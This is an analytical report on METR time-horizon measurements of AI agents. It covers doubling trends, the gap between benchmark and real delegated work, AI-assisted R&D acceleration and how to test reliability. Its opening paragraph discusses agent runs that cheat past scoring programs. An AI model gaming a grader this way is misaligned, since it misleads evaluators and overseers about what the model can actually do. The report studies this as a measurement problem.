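The measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. In a hypothetical example, an agent honestly completes 50% of its runs on ten-hour tasks, cheats its way past the scoring program in 20%, and fails the rest. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the 50% horizon is ten hours. If it discards them, the success rate rises to 62.5%, and with a slope β of 0.8 the horizon is 19 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is 29 hours.

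None of these choices is clearly correct. An agent that cheats may be unable to do the task, or it may have found an easier way to get the same score. As models get better at finding flaws in scoring programs, the difference between the strictest and most lenient scores could grow. A change in scoring policy could then look like a bend in the trend.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

If the long-tail view is right, horizons that require a higher success rate should grow more slowly than those that require a lower one. Agents would quickly learn the situations that most tasks involve, so the 50% horizon would keep growing, but the remaining rare situations would slow the growth of the 80% horizon.

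In the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. The ratio between them has since grown for individual leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists results that give ratios of 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14.

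On these figures, the 80% horizon grew 2.5-fold between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon grew four- to sixfold, depending on which suite's figure is used for GPT-5. The long-tail view predicts this slower growth at the higher success rate.

However, much of the gap may come from how METR fits its curves. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and Barry's adjustment for them lowers Opus 4.6's ratio to about four. Those failures look more like slips than the result of rare situations, which should come up more often in long tasks.

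The same adjustment might also shrink the ratios for older models, so some lag could remain. In the summer of 2026, METR still described the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The 80% horizon has probably fallen somewhat behind, but its lag depends too much on the choice of curve to clearly support the long-tail view.

If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the 80% horizon every six, the ratio between them would grow 2.5-fold each year. Anyone using the 50% trend to forecast reliable agents would then have the wrong doubling time, even if METR's main plot stayed straight.

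### Other kinds of task

METR's July 2025 study, which estimated Tesla's horizon, also looked at other tasks outside METR's suite. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. For computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. Growth wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields, as with driving.

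The large gap in computer use may not have come from rare situations. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that 75% of the examined failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and clicking is about the most common thing an agent does on a computer. METR noted that this might not explain the equally poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena.

METR had only overall scores for many of the benchmarks in its comparison, so it had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. It also had little data from fields where AI performs poorly, and couldn't tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. Researchers may prefer to build benchmarks for tasks on which they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slowest fields.

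AI models have kept improving at computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds of success therefore rose from 1.9 to 2.6. Under the slope METR assumed in 2025, that corresponds to about half a doubling of the task horizon. This estimate is rough and relies on one company's tests, but it shows no sign of a stall.

Models have improved faster than expected at answering without first writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). *Think Fast*, a study based on data up to April 2026, predicted that the horizon for such answers could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that GPT-6 Astra had already reached about 30 minutes in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks used, so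 this estimate is also approaching the limits of its tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Fast growth on METR's mostly software tasks may therefore be due in large part to where developers have concentrated their training.

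### How forecasts of agent progress have done

Some forecasts of agent progress have been too high and others too low. Some of the forecasts in the table come from comments under tdo's posts, where the user β-redex compared GPT-5 with the fastest trend line in the "AI 2027" scenario.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 2025 | "AI 2027", fastest trend line | An 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025 | Too fast. Opus 4.6 had about an hour in February 2026 |
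| Aug. 2025 | β-redex | No model in 2025 with eight times GPT-5's horizon | Correct |
| Jan. 2026 | Cotra | A 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Too slow. About 40 hours in November |
| Mar. 2026 | Cotra | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Probably too fast |
| Apr. 2026 | Lee, extending a doubling time of six or seven months | A 40-hour horizon in 2027 | Too slow. Reached by November 2026 |
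| 2026 | *Think Fast* | 30 minutes without written reasoning by the end of the decade | Too slow. Reached in September 2026 |

In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would end the year below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would end above 40. The November estimate is at the edge of what Cotra considered likely. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra thought it no longer plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. If the horizon was 40 hours in November, it should reach 100 around April 2027, after 1.3 more doublings at the recent pace, so the revised forecast would be a few months early.

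Expectations of a sudden jump in 2025 also proved premature. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that very fast progress could produce an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and the measured horizon passed eight hours six months later. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before.

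People who doubted the fastest forecasts for 2025 were right, though they did not predict a stall. Another commenter under tdo's posts noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75% in August 2025, when "AI 2027" had predicted 85%. Progress can fall short of an accelerating forecast and still follow ordinary exponential growth, as it roughly did afterward. For 2026, the forecasts that assumed a return to the older, slower pace have been the least accurate.

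### Whether the slope can last

The best defense of the long-tail objection is that agents haven't yet reached the task lengths at which rare situations dominate. METR's measurements now extend to about a week, while the objection is mostly about projects that last months or years. In the model of rare situations, a ceiling can have almost no visible effect on the trend until the horizon gets close to it.

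Cotra gives a reason to doubt that such projects are a separate obstacle. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to split up, and projects that take years almost always consist of smaller ones. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the work while others carried out the pieces. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, because a large team can finish a project faster by dividing it but can't do much to speed up a single hard problem.

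Dividing a project into pieces limits the damage each rare situation does, though it doesn't remove those situations. Suppose a 2,000-hour project splits into 50 week-long pieces, and an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at each. If a reliable check catches every failure and attempts are independent, the agent needs about 100 attempts in total. If instead the agent fails every attempt at a third of the pieces, people have to do those 17 or so themselves. The agent would still save them a lot of work, but it couldn't finish the project alone.

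Cotra doubts that dividing large projects into smaller tasks will fully work. People on these projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that their written plans don't capture, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might be a two-month task. The rare situations could then occur mostly in the planning, where a mistake affects every piece.

Each doubling may also be getting harder, but developers may have hidden this by spending more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But eightfold growth for three more years would multiply revenue by about 500, which is hardly possible for companies already earning tens of billions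 of dollars. If the horizon trend depends on such rapid growth in spending, it will slow when spending growth slows.

AI could also be keeping the trend from slowing by helping with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

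METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

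If those figures are right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. Slowing the horizon trend by the same proportion would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 5.8. This conversion is rough because the index doesn't measure horizons and METR studied only one company. Still, it suggests that AI assistance may explain why the trend became steeper, and that the trend might not stall without it.

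The estimate could be far off. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The evidence also comes mostly from well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

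Other evidence of a research speed-up is less direct. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), at METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Progress also need not speed up as much as researchers' output, because experiments still need computing power and later discoveries may be harder to make.

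The METR study surprised some close followers of the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the unreleased models makes continuing acceleration look more likely.

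METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Unlike spending, AI assistance can grow as agents improve, because an agent that can do a week of research work is more useful to a laboratory than one that can do an hour. But this dependence on agents' abilities could also make a slowdown worse. If rare situations kept agents from handling longer research tasks, their contribution to research might stop growing just when developers needed it to get past those situations.

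## Do agents do worse on real work than on test tasks?

If tests leave out the rare and messy parts of a job, METR's plot could stay straight while agents improve more slowly at the work people give them. A forecaster who extended the benchmark trend would then expect agents to take over real projects sooner than they actually would. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that horizons on delegated work are already perhaps 15 to 40 times shorter than on test tasks. It is much harder to tell whether that gap is growing.

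### What test tasks leave out

Automatic scoring requires answers a program can check, so test designers favor tasks like making a slow function run faster over tasks like deciding which product to build. They also make each task self-contained, partly so that people hired from outside can attempt it on equal terms. The agent works alone, with no colleagues who hold some of the information it needs or change the request partway through.

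A test task might present a bug in a company's invoices as a folder of code with twelve failing tests. At work, the same bug might arrive as a message that customers in Japan think their invoices look wrong. The repair may be the same, but at work someone first has to find out what "wrong" means, which of two billing systems produced the invoices, and whether a colleague is about to replace that system.

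The choice of test tasks can also make agents look more capable than they are. In its January note, METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. That leaves out the kinds of work on which agents are improving most slowly.

Developers also know roughly what the test contains. As *How to game the METR plot* points out, anyone can read descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours. Most of the HCAST tasks that take about two or three hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate similar problems or buy them from a vendor. Training on them would improve real skills too, but the horizon would overstate progress on other kinds of work.

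Outside METR's suite, how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how well agents do it. METR's January note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. The note has no explanation for the lack of correlation.

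Some critics see a deeper problem than a biased sample of tasks. They argue that two tasks of the same length can demand quite different abilities, so a longer horizon on one kind of task is little evidence of progress on the other. They compare forecasting world-changing AI from the trend to forecasting a moon landing from records of Stone Age canoe trips, which could have grown steadily longer for centuries without bringing anyone closer to building a rocket.

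Defenders of the trend reply that forecasters can use an observed regularity without knowing why it holds, as with the steady fall in language models' prediction error as the models get larger. They add that the growth of horizons fits when programmers began to rely on AI. But we can't infer from a trend in software that scientific discovery follows the same trend.

The defense is stronger for a narrow forecast. To predict when agents will be able to do machine-learning engineering, a forecaster only needs METR's tasks to resemble that work. Such agents could speed up AI research by running more experiments, even if people still had to choose which ones to run. The speedup would be small if most of the extra experiments were uninformative or there was too little computing power to run them.

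### Messier tasks, rejected code and judgment

METR's data allow a limited test of whether agents do worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues checked METR's longer tasks for 16 features they expected to make real work harder for agents, such as a novel situation, a resource that could run out, or a need to coordinate in real time. Each feature added one point to a task's "messiness" score. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

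Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8% lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. If that relationship held well beyond the range of the data, moving from an average task to writing a research paper would cut an agent's success rate by at least half, and possibly almost to zero.

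But agents improved at similar rates on the cleaner and the messier tasks. Within METR's suite, messiness seems to have caused a constant gap in performance rather than slower improvement. This is only weak evidence that the same holds for real projects, because even the messier tasks were fairly clean. The total messiness score also doesn't show how much of the gap came from novelty and how much from the other 15 features.

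Maintainers may reject code even if it passes its tests. SWE-bench counts a change as a success if the project's tests pass. In March 2026 METR published a note on whether projects would accept such changes (linked from METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). According to *AI time horizons double every seven months* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

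At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 75% of bugs, the best score in August 2025, would get about 38% of its changes accepted. Under METR's formula with a β of 0.8, that drop is equivalent to a horizon about seven times shorter. If maintainers kept rejecting half of the passing changes however long the task, agents would never have an 80% horizon for acceptable code, even if their horizon on the tests kept doubling. However, a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change, so a first rejection isn't the same as a failed task.

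The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment, including the evaluation-design and philosophy tasks on which models fell short. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, attributes this shortfall to reinforcement learning being harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

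These results are hard to use in a forecast. A score of zero for the AI-designed evaluations doesn't show whether models are one doubling or ten doublings away from a useful design. We would also need to know how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful, since most research ideas come to nothing. Scoring a philosophical argument is a more informative case because it is neither long nor obviously rare. Models are weak at it, which suggests that poor feedback in training can hold them back even without a long tail.

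### How often agents finish delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the coding agents its researchers use, has the most detailed figures on delegated work. The table shows the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

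| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how much effort it thought a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. OpenAI also updated its method for this comparison, so the figures may not match those in its earlier reports.

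Applying METR's formula to the October figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, 18 times as long. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI's researchers may have used a mix of stronger and weaker models.

"Without human intervention" is also a demanding standard. In data that OpenAI released in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of such tasks when they could get help. Some interventions rescue a stuck agent, but others may happen because a researcher changed their mind.

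OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure only how much the agents improved. Suppose an agent completes 80% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If researchers learned what it was good at and raised the routine share of their requests from 19% to 51%, its success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. Researchers who came to trust agents could equally have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

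People have been giving agents longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated system to classify requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These users were outside OpenAI, but if its researchers' requests also became more ambitious, the company's figures understate how much agents improved.

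METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Some developers declined to join the study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to make that work much faster. METR acknowledges that the true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the one in the raw data.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring. If the two kinds of task were equally long and β were 0.8, the horizon for monitoring would be about 20 times the horizon for serving code. A single horizon for "work at OpenAI" thus averages over differences as large as the gap between benchmarks and real work.

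### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. The benchmark horizons in this comparison are estimates of what METR would measure, which Naam calculates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The size of the gap depends on which models Naam compares. At 80% success, the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google are for the models that the companies' own data cover. The best model available on September 1 has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

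METR's own results fit the smaller ratios better. If the usual four- to sixfold difference holds, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, a 33-fold gap puts the benchmark horizon at 6.6 hours, close to that range. The 26.7-hour estimate is about three to four times longer than the range implies, though it could reflect a stronger model than GPT-6 Astra. The gap could also be smaller than 33-fold. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 14 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is under three hours, and the gap between the benchmark and internal horizons is also about 14-fold.

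Internal horizons of 9 to 12 minutes also fall in the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, a slight improvement could raise an agent's horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which would cut a 33-fold gap to 13-fold.

Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections. One is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure, since a model could gain points on it without getting better at long tasks. But the rough agreement with METR's measurement suggests that the conversion doesn't explain most of the 33-fold gap.

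Naam has little data from Anthropic, which may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI and for redacting METR's study of its research. But a lead wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much better on benchmarks than on OpenAI's own work. Anthropic would have to be 18 months ahead at the recent pace for its internal horizon to be 33 times OpenAI's.

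The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to reach a speed that the hardware doesn't allow. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.8, this shortens its measured 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.6. If 20% or more are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon longer than zero. An estimate at 50% is therefore safer, and it still leaves a large gap.

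Errors in METR's human times are less likely to explain the gap. Even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered is small compared with the 33-fold gap. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap slightly.

### A constant gap or a widening one

If test horizons are always G times as long as horizons on real work, and both double every D months, agents reach each milestone on real work D × log₂(G) months later than on tests. At the recent pace, Naam's 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 18 months, which would move a one-year horizon on real work from mid-2028 to around the start of 2030.

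| Benchmark gap | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18-fold (OpenAI, 50% success) | 15 months | 29 months |
| 33-fold (Naam, OpenAI, 80% success) | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold (Naam, Google, 80% success) | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133-fold (Naam, best model on September 1) | 25 months | 49 months |

A widening gap between test and real-work horizons is worse for the forecast than a constant one because the delay keeps growing. Suppose horizons are now 33 times longer on tests than on real work, and double every 3.6 months on tests but every five months on real work. Agents would then reach a one-year horizon on real work 33 months later than on tests, and a ten-year horizon 38 months later.

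Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a check over a somewhat longer period, but the result depends on how steeply success falls with task length. The table shows two fits of METR's formula to the four percentages, one with a separate steepness β for each month and one with the same β for both.

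| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, β differs (1.0, then 0.66) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success, β differs | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% success, same β (0.83) | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% success, same β | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With a shared β, horizons on OpenAI's work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, so the gap didn't widen. With separate β values, the 80% horizon barely grew. Extending the trends gives a one-year horizon at 80% success in spring 2030 with the shared β, or in 2046 with separate values.

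We can't tell from the four percentages which fit is right, because they come from tasks of two to eight hours, and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks. METR found that a shared slope predicts its own results better, which favors the faster growth, but OpenAI's agents may really have improved less on short tasks than on long ones. Changes in delegation add uncertainty. So there is much better evidence that the gap is large than that it is widening.

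There is still some reason to expect the gap to widen. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that a program can't easily check. If that's right and benchmarks consist mostly of checkable tasks, horizons on benchmarks will grow faster than horizons on other work.

### Whether rare situations cause the gap

Missing context could explain much of the gap. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on the issues from METR's own code that contractors had fixed far more slowly than the regular maintainers. The agents did about as well as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times. On these issues, agents performed like capable newcomers, and METR's horizons already compare agents with newcomers.

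If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same difference would account for a factor of 5 to 18 in Naam's 33-fold gap, leaving a gap of about two- to sevenfold. The full gap would still matter to an employer, because giving an agent a job that takes a maintainer one hour saves the employer only that hour, even if a newcomer would have needed ten.

Several of the other failures also come from common situations at work. Maintainers apply their project's conventions to every change, so an agent that breaks them isn't failing because the situation is rare. Requests are also often vague, and an agent that can't ask what a colleague meant may do the wrong task well. The results on judgment tasks suggest that poor feedback is a cause of failure there.

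The difference between agents' success rates on monitoring and serving code at OpenAI is harder to interpret. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for unusual events, so agents might do badly at it if rare situations were their main weakness. But if most runs go smoothly, an agent could get most monitoring tasks right without ever recognizing a rare fault. The low success rate on serving code may be due to missing context, since this code usually has to fit into a large existing system, or the code may simply be hard to write.

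Rare situations and missing context also overlap, because a company's own rules and systems are rare in training data but routine for its employees. The company can deal with this part of the long tail by giving the agent the relevant documents or letting it ask someone, but nobody can write instructions for a fault that has never happened. None of these studies recorded how often agents had met similar situations in training, so they don't show how many of the remaining failures came from unprecedented situations.

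## Which measurements would tell a stall from a continuing trend

The results so far fit four futures. Horizons could stall, grow more slowly, or keep doubling every few months. The horizon measured on tests could also keep doubling at that rate while agents improve more slowly at delegated work.

It would take years to distinguish a stall from a slower trend using METR's plot alone. Suppose agents keep improving at 3.6 months per doubling but never learn to handle certain situations, which cap their horizon at 80 hours. The horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 73 hours a year later. On an exponential trend with a 14-month doubling time, it would grow to 72. By November 2028 the horizons would be 79 and 131 hours, which still differ by less than the usual factor-of-two uncertainty in METR's estimates. They would not clearly differ until late 2029, at 80 and 238 hours. If the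 3.6-month doubling continued without a cap, the difference would be clear much sooner, because the horizon would reach about 400 hours in November 2027.

### What each outcome would look like

Other measurements could settle the question earlier or show the cause. The thresholds and dates in this table are this report's own suggestions, not published standards. They are based on the assumptions that the task horizon doubles every 7 to 14 months in a slower trend and that success follows METR's formula with a β of about 0.8.

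| Measurement in November 2028 | Stall | Slower trend | Continuing trend | Widening benchmark gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on test tasks | Under 100 hours, with little growth in the past year | 100 to 500 hours | Over 1,000 hours | Over 1,000 hours |
| Ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon | May fall to a quarter of its first measured value | Within a factor of two of its first value | Within a factor of two of its first value | Steady on tests, falling on delegated work |
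| Share of failures of a kind not seen before | Over half, and new kinds turn up as often per hour as a year earlier | Over half, but new kinds turn up 15–70% less often per hour than a year earlier | Any share, but new kinds turn up at least 80% less often per hour | Much higher on delegated work than on tests |
| Four-to-eight-hour delegated tasks completed unaided | Under 50% | 55% to 80% | Over 90% | Under 80% |
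| Agreement between repeated runs | Agents solve under a quarter of the tasks that the best model of 2027 failed in every run | A quarter to a half | Over half | Over half on tests, under a quarter on delegated work |

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, so testers would first have to establish a starting value for its ratio to the 50% horizon. The ratio would fall during a stall if the situations that agents can't learn cluster in certain tasks, so a fall would be a warning sign. A few impossible tasks at every length would then rule out a 99% horizon while the 50% horizon kept growing. If such situations were spread evenly through all work, both horizons would level off together, so a stall could also happen without changing the ratio.

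The share of failures that are of a new kind is also ambiguous by itself. A learner that has to see each kind of situation before it can handle it fails only on new kinds, yet its horizon can grow exponentially. The better sign of a stall is that new kinds of failure stop becoming rarer per hour of work.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Two years later, that share would be 96% if the task horizon doubled every 3.6 months, 80% if it doubled every seven months, and 59% if it doubled every 14 months. A share below 80% would suggest a slower trend if the horizon measured on tests had also slowed, and a widening gap between test results and delegated work if it hadn't.

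When repeated runs of an agent agree, its failures are concentrated on particular tasks, but this doesn't show whether later agents will solve those tasks. GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, the failure rate on those tasks near GPT-5's horizon should drop from 50% to about 14%. For that to happen, later agents would have to solve, at least some of the time, more than half of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

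### Evidence that fits every outcome

Demonstrations are consistent with all four outcomes, because an agent can occasionally succeed at a task it usually fails. Even a year-long project completed without help would be weak evidence that the agent could complete the next one, unless the developer also disclosed how many projects the agent had attempted.

Average scores fit all four too, because they don't separate random slips from tasks that an agent fails every time. Reliability scores can also mislead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on general research questions and customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. This doesn't necessarily indicate a stall, because the researchers designed the reliability score to be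 independent of accuracy. One component is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task. On this component, an agent that fails every run gets a perfect 1, and one that improves from 20% success to 80% stays at 0.36.

The shape of one AI model's single-run horizon curve is also little help in telling a stall from a continuing trend, though the horizon's growth over several years is informative. Zhao proved that the same curve can come from failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within each task. METR also found that reasonable changes to its statistical model generally leave the horizons inside their wide confidence intervals.

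### How many trials a test needs

High reliability is hard to measure because failures become too rare to count. Suppose an agent fails each independent trial with probability r. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

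e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

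Waymo had covered nearly that distance by June 2026, mostly by carrying passengers. The 275-million-mile figure also applies only if there are no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, a company would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, driving that far would take 43 years.

The rule of three also fits Thomas Kwa's estimate, in METR's January note, that a 99% horizon would need about 300 diverse tasks per length band. That number is close to a minimum, though. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass all 300 only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test despite being good enough.

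The cost of timing people on tasks depends on how long the tasks are. At METR's usual pay and four attempts per task, timing 300 ten-minute tasks would cost $10,000, and timing 300 week-long tasks would cost $2.4 million. Writing the tasks would cost more.

Testers can't save money by repeating a small set of tasks. If an agent always fails 2% of all tasks, there is a 36% chance that a set of 50 includes none of them, and running each of the 50 six times, for 300 runs in total, doesn't change that chance.

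Mislabeled tasks, on which the scoring program rejects correct work, can ruin such a test. If 1% of tasks are mislabeled, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing all 300. Kwa therefore says the error rate must be far below 1%. Some benchmarks have much higher error rates. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Passing all 26 would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

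A tester can find wrongly rejected work by checking the few failures by hand. Wrongly accepted work is harder to find because it is mixed in with hundreds of successes. Correcting only the wrongly rejected work would make agents look better than they are.

### Cutting one task at several lengths

To find out whether agents get worse as they work or longer tasks are simply harder, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut at several lengths. A test could work like this:

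1. Choose 16-hour projects in which a program can check the work after two, four and eight hours.
2. Make a separate task that ends at each of these points, as well as one for the whole project.
3. Run the agent about 40 times on each version.
4. In another 40 runs, start the agent at the eight-hour point with correct work by an expert.

Suppose the agent completes the first eight hours in 80% of runs and the whole project in 40%. Half of the runs that completed the first part then failed in the second. If the agent completes the second part 80% of the time when it starts from the expert's work, its own earlier work is probably causing the failures, perhaps through hidden mistakes or an overlong record. If it still succeeds only half the time, the second part is harder than the first. With 40 runs in each group, a tester would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50%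 and 80%.

The tester would then look for an obstacle by checking whether the failed runs stopped at the same place. Zhao also suggests inserting errors to measure how well agents recover. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment varied length in this way, but for an artificial task. In November 2026, Zhao was still calling for such tests on tasks like METR's.

### Inserting rare events into routine tasks

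If the long-tail objection is right, rarity itself makes agents fail. A researcher could test this by adding unusual events to routine tasks that an agent almost always completes. For example, a storage service might confirm that it has saved a file when it hasn't. The researcher would pair each rare event with a common one that people find equally hard, and search large collections of public text to check which events are actually rare.

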